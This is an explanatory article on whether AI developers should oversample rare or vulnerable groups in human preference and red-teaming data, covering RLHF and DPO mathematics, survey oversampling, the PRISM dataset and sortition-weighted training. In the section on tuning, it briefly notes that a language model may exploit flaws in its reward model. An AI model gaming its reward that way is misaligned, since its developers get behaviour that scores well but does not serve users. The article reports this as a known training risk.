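# Oversampling Rare and Vulnerable User Groups in AI Feedback Data

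## How human feedback trains a language model, and whose feedback it is

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the web. The model learns language and facts from this writing, but also a tendency to reproduce any abuse, bias and bad advice it contains. Developers therefore train the model further on human judgements. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one, and their recorded choices make up preference data. People also try to provoke the model into behaving badly, which is called red-teaming.

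Some groups hardly appear in either kind of data because they are small. Others appear often enough, but a bad answer could harm them more. People disagree about whether developers should deliberately collect more feedback from such groups than their share of the population would supply, and much of the disagreement depends on how feedback enters a model.

### From a choice to a changed model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people rank several answers to the same prompt. If more than one person ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and finally uses the scores to tune the language model.

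Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the first step with a record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer. For training, the standard method reduces this record to a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and leaves out who the rater was.

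To turn such records into scores, developers assume that every answer has a hidden reward, r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so the scale has no natural zero. As a result, when both answers would hurt the reader, a comparison can show which is less bad but not that both are unacceptable.

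To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then train it to make the choices people made as probable as possible, on average across all the comparisons. Each comparison counts equally, so a group's influence on the scores depends on its share of the comparisons.

Developers then tune the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

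Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. For the objective just described there is an exact formula for the best possible tuned model: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of how much likelier the tuned model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so that term cancels. Writing π for the tuned model's probabilities and π₀ for the starting model's, what goes into the Bradley–Terry formula is

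r(A) − r(B) = β [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

and the developer can fit the language model to the comparisons directly.

Both routes assume, as Liu and colleagues spell out, that all raters choose by the same underlying preferences. Where that is false, the fitted reward can be biased. Suppose 2% of raters belong to a group that picks answer B nine times in ten, while everyone else picks A nine times in ten. Overall, A wins 88.4% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 2.03 points in the fitted reward. Without the group, the lead would be 2.20. Including the group therefore barely changes the score, and the tuned model still favours A, even for the group's members. But the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so if something in the prompt reveals who is asking, the reward model can in principle score the same answer differently.

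### How red-teaming data differ

A rater in a comparison task judges the answers they are shown, while a red-teamer writes prompts to try to make the model fail, sometimes over many turns. The red-teaming record includes the whole attempt and a judgement of whether the model failed and how badly. Developers can turn a failure into preference data by pairing it with a better answer, or keep it as a test for later models. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests drawn partly from human red-teaming and partly from real use.

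The make-up of the sample is crucial for preference data, which are used to estimate how often people choose one answer over another. Red-teaming is a search for dangerous failures, and each failure needs to be found only once. A failure is worth fixing whether 2% or 40% of testers could have found it, so having someone on the team who knows where to look matters more than the proportions of the team.

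### Who gives the feedback

The role of raters is less settled than the mathematics. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold some authority over the system, as a random sample of the public might. OpenAI's researchers openly took the first view in their 2022 InstructGPT project. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. The same year, Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The raters' role matters for small groups because, Coyne argues, complaints about an unrepresentative pool have force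 only if raters supply evidence or hold authority, not if they merely extend the designers' judgement.

Screening can remove minority raters after they have been recruited. A rater who consistently wants something unusual will fail an agreement test, just as a careless one will. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) screened for inconsistency instead, and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, yet technical reports may not mention screening. Most of the major RLHF papers do not state how much their raters agreed with one another, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).

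Developers now give much of the work to people they do not employ. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 investigation for the research organisation SOMO, Silva traced at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, such as Appen and Sama, and others are crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker and Scale AI, where large pools of online workers take on single tasks or projects. Twenty of the 30 are headquartered in the United States, though workers in poorer countries do much of the labour. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta declined to disclose which annotation services they used.

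Anthropic discloses little more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is some 210 pages long but has only two sentences about the company's crowd workers. They do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" through data work platforms that must meet standards on pay and safety. The company leaves out how many workers there are, where they live and who they are.

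Ordinary users contribute too. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, the company may train on a chat if the user has pressed a thumbs or feedback button or has otherwise agreed. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs, along with data that "OpenAI and our vendors" create, some of it with experienced professionals. A thumbs rating is a weaker signal than a comparison because it covers only one answer, and it comes only from users who choose to give one. Developers also use AI models to rank answers, which costs far less than using human raters. Neither summary describes the human raters, and the form both companies filled in has no field for them.

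*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score for training data acquisition was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. One of the twelve indicators in that category covers data workers' pay, location and legal protections. None covers their age, health, disability or first language, so an outsider could not tell from even a perfect score, which IBM has, whether a given minority had any say. Some published preference datasets include more detail about their raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment dataset used 3,603 raters in five countries, paid $28 to $90 an hour. For the leading commercial models, nobody outside the companies can currently check whether a small group is over- or under-represented.

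### Rare groups and vulnerable users

A group is rare if a random sample of ordinary size would include few or none of its members. Piano tuners are an example. A model may well serve them badly, because hardly any raters could judge an answer about their trade, but a bad answer is no more likely to harm a piano tuner than anyone else. A user is vulnerable if their circumstances make an answer more likely to harm them than other people, or make the harm more severe. Teenagers are vulnerable but common, and OpenAI applies separate safety boundaries to users under 18. If teenagers are missing from a pool of raters, it is because the developer recruited in a way that left them out, not because they are scarce.

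Many people are both rare and vulnerable users, such as someone with a rare disease who asks what they can safely eat. Some of the people at risk are not users at all. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The patient bears the consequences of a mistake but never uses the system, so a feedback button won't collect their views.

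A rare or vulnerable group needs its own data only if other people's data is a poor guide to how the model should treat that group. This can happen in three ways.

Members of the group may face situations that others do not. A blind person who works on a spreadsheet through a screen reader will ask things that sighted raters never think to ask. The problem in this case is missing comparisons rather than disagreement, and the reward model has to extrapolate from the most similar cases it has.

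A group may also want different answers to questions that everyone asks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the everyday example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy, and notes that there may be no single correct preference. In such cases, extra data from the group conflicts with everyone else's data on the same prompts. The extra data can help the group if the model has some information about who is asking. Otherwise, any gain for the group makes the answers worse for other users.

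Finally, an answer that suits most people may harm people in a vulnerable group. Tips for cutting calories, for example, are ordinary advice but dangerous to someone with anorexia. Comparisons capture this poorly even when the rater belongs to the group, because they record which answer the rater picked but not how much was at stake. A choice that might prevent a relapse therefore counts as much in training as a choice between two biscuit recipes.

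### Collecting more and counting more

If a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons and a group makes up 2% of users, proportional sampling gives that group about 200 comparisons and everyone else about 9,800.

Two hundred judgements may come from too few people to represent the group. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. At that rate, about 150 raters would fill the whole budget, and only three of them would belong to the group. A random draw of 150 raters would include nobody from the group about one time in twenty.

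Oversampling means collecting more than the proportional share of comparisons from a group, for example 1,000 out of 10,000 instead of 200. Weighting means keeping the 200 and counting each more heavily in training. A weight of about 5.4 gives the group a tenth of the total influence, the same as 1,000 comparisons at normal weight.

Oversampling and weighting are easy to confuse because both have the same effect on the group's share of the fit, but only oversampling gives the developer more information about the group. Suppose the group splits roughly evenly between two kinds of answer. The developer can estimate that split to within about 7 percentage points from 200 independent judgements, and to within about 3 from 1,000. If a situation comes up in one of every 500 requests from the group, 200 comparisons will miss it entirely about two times in three, and 1,000 will miss it about one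 time in seven. Weighting doesn't make the estimate more precise or reduce the chance of missing the situation, and it multiplies the effect of those three raters' quirks by 5.4.

A developer can also collect 1,000 comparisons from the group and give each a weight of about 0.18. The group then has 2% of the influence again, but the developer knows far more about what its members want.

| Design | Comparisons from the group | Weight of each | Group's share of the influence | Margin of error on the group's own preference |
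|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 200 | 1 | 2% | ±7 points |
| Weighting only | 200 | 5.4 | 10% | ±7 points |
| Oversampling only | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | ±3 points |
| Oversampling, then weighting down | 1,000 | 0.18 | 2% | ±3 points |

The margins assume independent judgements, so with only a handful of raters the real uncertainty is larger.

Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool of raters, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which matches the population's proportions. Oversampling makes a pool more diverse and less representative, and giving the oversampled groups' ratings less weight afterwards restores the proportions. Whether to restore them depends on the raters' role. Coyne thinks weighting by group membership may be justified where raters supply evidence or hold authority, but is unlikely to be justified where they merely stand in for the designers.

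A larger share does not settle a direct disagreement either. In the earlier case, where the group picks B nine times in ten and everyone else picks A just as often, raising the group's influence from 2% to 10% cuts A's lead from 2.03 points to 1.52, so A still wins. The group would need half of the total influence for the two answers to tie.

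## The case for overrepresenting small and vulnerable groups

Advocates of oversampling small groups argue that a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback follows the majority. To correct the model for a small group, developers need to know what its members want, and a proportional sample includes too few of them to show that. A bad answer can also seriously harm members of some groups, so the stakes are high relative to their numbers. Advocates conclude that such groups should supply a larger share of the data than their share of users. Researchers defend different parts of this argument, and not all of the parts support the same remedy.

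### How pooling favours the majority

Personalised reward models are meant to adapt their scores to the user. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a way to fit reward models to several groups, starts from the premise that even these models tend to learn what the majority prefers, because the majority supplies most of the data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that groups with too little weight in training may get answers of lower quality, relevance or safety, but it doesn't measure this risk. The imbalance can be large even in open projects. Ziems and colleagues describe alignment data from more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, with English, German and Spanish making up about 80%.

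Suppose that 98% of users prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 0.8, and the remaining 2% prefer it with probability 0.1. If everyone contributes in proportion, the pooled rate is

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.786

and answer 1 wins. Tuning then widens the margin. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and the penalty strength β is 0.1, a common setting, the DPO formula makes the tuned model about 450,000 times likelier to give answer 1 than answer 2. More than a fifth of the choices favoured answer 2, but almost nobody will see it.

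Now let the developer oversample the group until it supplies 12.5% of the data. The pooled rate falls to 0.71. Answer 1 still wins, and the tuned model is still thousands of times likelier to give it, so users would notice no difference. The answers tie when the group's share, s, satisfies

0.8(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.5

which gives a share of about 43%. Above that, the tuned model swings to answer 2, and it does so for everyone.

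Among 1,000 users, that swing would give 16 more members of the group their preferred answer and deprive 588 other people of theirs. So when tastes conflict and the model can't tell users apart, oversampling only changes which users don't get the answer they prefer, and a modest amount of oversampling leaves that unchanged.

Oversampling works much better when the group's preferences don't conflict with the majority's, as with blind users' questions about screen readers, or when the model can tell who is asking. In these cases, the majority's preferences don't override the group's, and adding the group's data does little harm to other users. But the reward model still needs enough examples from the group to learn from.

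### What a larger sample buys

Those examples are scarce even in datasets designed to be diverse. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Their sample included 21 non-binary people, eight Indigenous people and three Sikhs. Researchers who study groups often set a minimum well above these numbers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which trains models to take the view most common in a given group, uses a survey question for a group only if more than 30 of its members answered it.

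PRISM also shows how unreliable small panels are. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of their participants and ranked the 21 models by each subset's ratings. With 100 people, the top position was spread fairly evenly among the best ten models across draws. With 10 people, each pair of models was compared about once on average, and almost any model could rank highly.

In the earlier example, a developer has 10,000 comparisons, 200 of them from a 2% group. If the group splits evenly between two answers, the standard error is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, about half the margin of error used earlier. With 1,250 comparisons from the group, it would be 1.4 points. The developer could then reliably tell an even split from a 55–45 one, which they often couldn't do with 200.

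The price is a slightly worse picture of the population as a whole. To restore the true proportions, the developer gives each of the group's 1,250 comparisons a weight of 0.16 and each of the other 8,750 a weight of 1.12. Unequal weights waste some information, and the usual way to express the loss is an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as precise:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / 11,008 ≈ 9,080

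Survey statisticians describe the same loss with the design effect. Srinath's *Design Effects in Surveys that Require Oversampling of Certain Subpopulations* defines it as the variance under the chosen design divided by the variance under simple random sampling of the same size. In this example it is 1.10. Oversampling is a very good way to learn about a small group here, because it cuts the group's standard error by 60% while raising the whole population's only from 0.50 to 0.52 points.

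It does depend on recruiting more people: about 19 raters from the group at Community Alignment's median rate, instead of three.

### How household surveys do it

Survey organisations have long made the same trade-off. Kalton and Anderson (1986) distinguish questions about a rare group, such as what proportion of people with hearing loss have hearing aids, from questions about everyone, such as the average cost of treating hearing loss across the whole population. Oversampling helps most with the first kind. Pollsters also oversample, and Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* explains that they then use weighting to correct the overall figures.

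Finding members of a rare group is harder than weighting their responses. Kalton's review, *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009), notes that sampling is fairly straightforward if a survey's list of potential respondents already identifies members of the group. The main decision is then how far to oversample. Without such a list, researchers have to search for members, and Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2009), the journal that published the review, lists the main methods. Researchers can screen large numbers of people with a short questionnaire, sample more heavily in areas where the group is common, combine several lists, recruit at places that members visit, or accumulate respondents over several years. Surveys often use more than one of these methods.

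Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, worked out how much the choice of area helps. If P is the group's share of an area's population and c is the cost of a full interview divided by the cost of screening one person, the best sampling rate for the area is proportional to

√(P / (P(c − 1) + 1))

With c equal to 1, this means sampling city blocks that are at least 60% Black at nearly seven times the rate of blocks that are under 10% Black. This cuts the variance of estimates about Black Americans by 44% for the same total cost. If an interview costs 20 times as much as a screening, the reduction is only 6%, because finding people is no longer the main expense. At that same cost ratio, the reduction is still 26% for American Indians and Alaska Natives, who were 0.9% of the population. A survey has to screen about 110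 people at random to find one, so finding them remains a major expense.

AI developers face a similar calculation. PRISM's task took 70 minutes on average. If a screening question takes one minute, finding one member of a 2% group takes about 50 minutes of screening, which adds roughly 70% to the cost of each rater. If only one person in a thousand belongs to the group, screening takes nearly 17 hours. Targeting particular areas won't help much with a condition such as anorexia, which isn't concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Recruiting through clinics or support groups would be quicker, but it would miss people who have never sought help, whose needs may differ. Online screening also works only if people are willing to say they belong to the group.

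A survey can report the group's result separately, but an ordinary reward model has no separate output for each group. If the developer pools the 1,250 comparisons with everyone else's and weights them back to 2%, the expected result in the earlier example is still 0.786. The developer knows more about the group, but the model's outputs are no better for the group. The extra data can benefit the group only if the developer uses it for something other than a pooled average.

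Developers can use a group's data to test how often the reward model agrees with the group, or to build a separate reward model. *PAFO* first trains a reward model on everyone's data and then continues training it on a minority group's data alone, so the model keeps what it learned from the majority and changes only what doesn't fit the group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) goes further and discards any minority comparison that the general reward model already gets right, treating it as a generic preference. The aim is to use scarce data only to learn what is distinctive about the group.

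That filter also concentrates mistakes. Suppose a group supplies 1,000 comparisons, its members disagree with the general model on 100 of them, and 5% of all records are misclicks. The filter keeps 95 genuine disagreements, but also 45 misclicks on questions where the group agrees with the model. About a third of the remaining data is then wrong, compared with 5% before. A developer using this method would want several members of the group to judge each pair, which requires even more oversampling.

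### When severity outweighs numbers

The argument from severity is different because it would justify giving a small group more influence even if the developer already knew exactly what its members wanted. In the example above, switching to answer 2 helps 16 people but denies 588 others the answer they prefer. The switch reduces total harm only if a wrong answer harms a member of the group more than about 37 times as much as it harms anyone else.

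The case for overrepresenting a small group depends on how much more a bad answer harms its members than a more cautious answer harms everyone else. It seems quite plausible that the difference is large for someone with anorexia who receives tips for cutting calories, since a relapse can put them in hospital, while most people who get a more cautious answer lose a little convenience. It would be absurd to claim such a difference for a disagreement about tone or length. Developers can't work out the ratio of these harms from preference comparisons, and neither Kirk and colleagues nor Coyne estimates it. They would need evidence from outside the preference data, such as clinical studies or records of actual incidents.

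Severity is also a poor reason to raise a group's share of the whole dataset. People with anorexia have more at stake than others when they ask about dieting, but not when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. If they supplied 43% of all the comparisons, they would gain influence over both. Severity justifies giving extra weight to prompts where the harm differs between groups, and working harder to get those answers right. That work will often produce a third answer that serves nearly everyone, such as advice about balanced meals that leaves out calorie targets. Raters might reveal such an answer if they can write their own or explain the problem, but not if they can only choose between two bad ones.

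Some moral arguments for overrepresentation don't depend on a ratio of harms. Coyne observes that people tend to accept majority rule more readily when those who lose on one issue have a chance to win on others. A group with unusual needs may lose on the same issues every time, which weakens the majority's claim to decide them. Coyne also holds that when raters supply evidence about difficult or sensitive matters, developers should favour those with relevant expertise or judgement. Living with a condition may provide some of that. If raters instead have the authority to decide, oversampling undermines their claim to that authority unless responses are weighted to restore the population's proportions.

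Kirk and colleagues treat participation as a matter of justice in its own right. They value input from people who know their own community's needs, but they recognise that paying people to rate answers is a limited form of participation, since raters don't usually share in the profits. This is a reason to include small groups, but it doesn't determine how many comparisons each should contribute.

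### PRISM's sampling experiment

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, is the best-known attempt to measure how the choice of raters affects other people. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Most then held up to six conversations, split between topics of their choice, topics close to their values and topics controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers. The sample included groups of about 300 people each in the United States and Britain, chosen to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity.

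People from different backgrounds raised different subjects and judged the models differently. Women and non-binary people, for example, discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Still, people from a mix of backgrounds discussed most subjects, and participants disagreed even about identical exchanges. Three participants who asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes" scored it 71, 17 and 17.

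Kirk and colleagues then tested what would happen if a panel of participants chose one model for everyone. They drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative sample, and panels of 100 made up entirely of men, of white people or of people aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model with the highest average rating among its members. The researchers measured how well the choice suited the whole population, and separately how well it suited people who were not male, people who were not white and people under 45. Their two measures of welfare were the average rating people gave the chosen model and how often they had picked it as the best when it was an option. They repeated the draws many times to get a distribution of outcomes for each kind of panel.

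Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. All-male panels did worse for the US population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to do better than representative panels for the US population as a whole, meaning that they were at least as likely to reach any given level of average welfare. But they left non-white people worse off.

That result supports the first premise of the case for oversampling and shows why an average score can't settle the matter. Sampling noise may explain part of the result. Most of the US population is white, so 100 white raters measure the majority's taste with less noise than a mixed panel of 100. A developer who judged panels by average satisfaction could conclude that leaving minorities out was an improvement.

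But the experiment did not test oversampling. No panel gave a minority more than its share, and the groups whose welfare the researchers measured were all large. The panels also only chose among existing models. Kirk and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train models on feedback from different groups, but this was beyond the scope of their work. They also warn that the samples are too small to be representative in ways they did not measure, and that they can't separate differences in taste from differences in what people talked about. A panel might choose a model because the model is good at the subjects its members raise. The British results were broadly similar.

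In the US sample, no model was people's favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Any single model will disappoint many users, and changing the panel can't do much about that.

### Later tests

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) later used PRISM to check whether reward models fit some groups worse than others. It measured how often each of nine openly available reward models agreed with participants about which of two answers was better. For each participant characteristic, it compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

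| Characteristic | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, across nine reward models | Reward models with a statistically significant difference (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 points | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points | 4 |

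The ethnicity result is the most convincing because the difference appears in all nine models and doesn't depend on a few people. The religion gaps are wider but harder to interpret, because comparing the best- and worst-served groups tends to single out the smallest ones, whose results vary most by chance. PRISM has only six followers of folk religions. At PRISM's average of 5.3 conversations each, with six pairs of answers per opening message, they would supply about 190 comparisons, enough to estimate their agreement to within about 7 points either way. One reward model had a 10-point religion gap that was not statistically significant. The audit is therefore limited by the same shortage of data that oversampling is meant to fix.

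Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect where companies recruit their raters. That is plausible, but the study didn't vary the raters, so it can't show that more data from a poorly served group would close the gap. A cheaper fix would be to prompt the reward model with a description of the group whose preferences it should follow. Elle (2025) tried this in *Reward Model Perspectives* and found that it wasn't enough. The reward models matched several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

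Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later came closest to running the experiment PRISM could not, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison and repeated the tests on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and using white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved toxicity scores by 3.4 points.

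So the choice of raters does change the trained model, by a modest amount. But a lower score on a common scale doesn't show that the resulting model serves Black users worse, or that they would like it less. Black participants had rated the same answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants had, which may have left less for training to correct. Members of the same group also often disagreed. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. None of the groups was rare, and training on one group alone is not the same as giving it a larger share of a mixed dataset.

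How the developer handled disagreement among raters mattered more than who the raters were. Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict for each answer. This is particularly important for small groups, because if three raters judge each answer and a group makes up an eighth of the pool, its members will outnumber the others on only about 4% of answers. A developer could pay to recruit six times as many people from a rare group and then lose most of their input by using majority verdicts.

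## The case for a panel that mirrors the population

The main alternative to oversampling is a panel of raters that mirrors the population, so that a group making up 2% of the population also makes up 2% of the raters. Its defenders see feedback on a widely used model as something like a vote. They think everyone's vote should count equally, and that a company shouldn't decide which groups deserve extra influence.

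### Equal votes and equal chances

The argument draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, begin with everyone an AI system will affect, including people who don't use it. Developers can't ask all of them, so they need a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same model. One suggestion is to borrow methods from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations.

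Anonymity, a standard requirement in voting theory, means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. It rules out counting some people's votes more than others'. Political equality also concerns who gets a ballot. In a simple random draw everyone has the same chance of a seat, which *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) treats as an equal say in the decision. Oversampling can satisfy anonymity, since each rating still counts once, but it gives members of some groups a better chance of being asked.

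A random draw is also proportional, on average, for every group, including groups that nobody thought to list. To oversample, a developer has to name the groups, and their extra seats come from everyone else. If the developer raises one 2% group to 12.5% of the raters, another 2% group falls to about 1.8%, and the developer has to explain why the first group deserved the seats more than the second. Population shares at least come from a census that outsiders can check.

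*EGGROLL-IPO* (Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues) notes that leading AI companies align their models to constitutions and specifications they write themselves, and that this is an organisational choice rather than a technical necessity. A company that also chose which members of the public to favour would have even more control over how its models behave.

The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* argues that equality doesn't require proportional numbers, even in citizen assemblies. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether voting norms apply to AI feedback at all, since a developer might have good reason to give experienced raters more weight. The case for mirroring the population seems strongest on contested questions of value, such as how a model should discuss abortion. It is much weaker on whether dieting advice is safe for someone with anorexia,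 because most people may not know.

### How sortition corrects a skewed pool

A simple random draw mirrors the population only if the people invited accept. Typically 2 to 5% do, according to Flanigan and colleagues, and they differ from those who decline. Organisers of citizens' assemblies therefore gather a pool of volunteers, set quotas (such as a minimum and maximum number of women), and select a panel from the pool by lottery, a procedure called sortition.

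Quotas give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others. If graduates make up 40% of a population but 80% of the volunteers, each non-graduate volunteer needs six times a graduate's chance for the panel to match the population. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when the pool is skewed. Organisers therefore try to keep the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

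*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, an algorithm that searches all the lotteries that meet the quotas for the one that makes the lowest chance of any volunteer being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one young and one old member. The pool contains one young woman, one old man, three young men and three old women. There are ten possible panels, because the organiser can pair the young woman with the old man, or any young man with any old woman. Picking one of the ten at random would give the young woman a 10% chance of a seat and each young man a 30% chance. LEXIMIN pairs the young woman with the old man a quarter of the time, which gives all eight volunteers a 25% chance.

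### The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied LEXIMIN to AI feedback. Their pool was the 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset who had supplied usable comparisons. To make the panel resemble US adults, they set quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, gender and age. Each category could deviate from its population share by up to a tenth of that share. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members.

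For the Hard Panel, Sana and colleagues drew one such panel and trained a model on only its members' comparisons, 5,737 of the 57,750 available. They first averaged each rater's comparisons, so that a rater who made 80 had no more influence than one who made 20.

The Soft Panel keeps all the raters and weights each one by their chance of selection. If πᵢ is rater i's chance, and Lᵢ measures how badly the model fits that rater's choices on average, training minimises

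(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / 145

The chances add up to 145 because every panel has 145 seats. This formula also equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, since rater i appears in a share πᵢ of them and contributes Lᵢ/145 each time. Training on the Soft Panel therefore amounts to training on all of those panels at once.

### A test against principles from the public

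Sana and colleagues took their standard for what the public wants from Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 public-input project that recruited about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, which led to a constitution of 75 clauses. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the competing models' answers to each question five times, producing 15,000 rankings.

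The models compared were versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues trained models on the two panels, on all of PRISM unweighted, and on PRISM's own census-matched US sample. In the scores below, a model earns four points for ranking first out of five and none for ranking last.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score at 1B | Score at 3B | Score at 8B |
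|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at every size. Against the model trained on all of PRISM, the Hard Panel model won 61.8% of head-to-head comparisons at 8B, and the Soft Panel model won 52.0%.

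The two panels have the same objective on average, so if representativeness explained the Hard Panel's lead, the Soft Panel should have done about as well. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN helps by protecting people in scarce categories and treating similar raters alike, but the Soft Panel uses the same lottery.

Repetition in training might explain more. Every trained model received 3,538 updates, or about two passes through the full dataset, 12 through the US sample and 20 through the Hard Panel's data. The scores rise in the same order. The ranking stayed the same when Sana and colleagues shortened training on the two smaller datasets until those models had changed about as much as the others, but those models still saw each comparison many more times than the others did. Training a model on 145 raters picked at random would have tested this explanation, but none of the five models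 was trained that way. Oddly, the Hard Panel beat the US sample at matching American principles even though only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

The Soft Panel gives cleaner evidence because its model was trained on the same comparisons as the unweighted one. Its advantage is small, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4% around that 52.0%. Part of the advantage may come from counting every rater equally before applying the weights, which was not done for the unweighted model.

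The ICML 2026 version, retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and makes a more cautious claim, calling the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still does best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a single panel discards better data.

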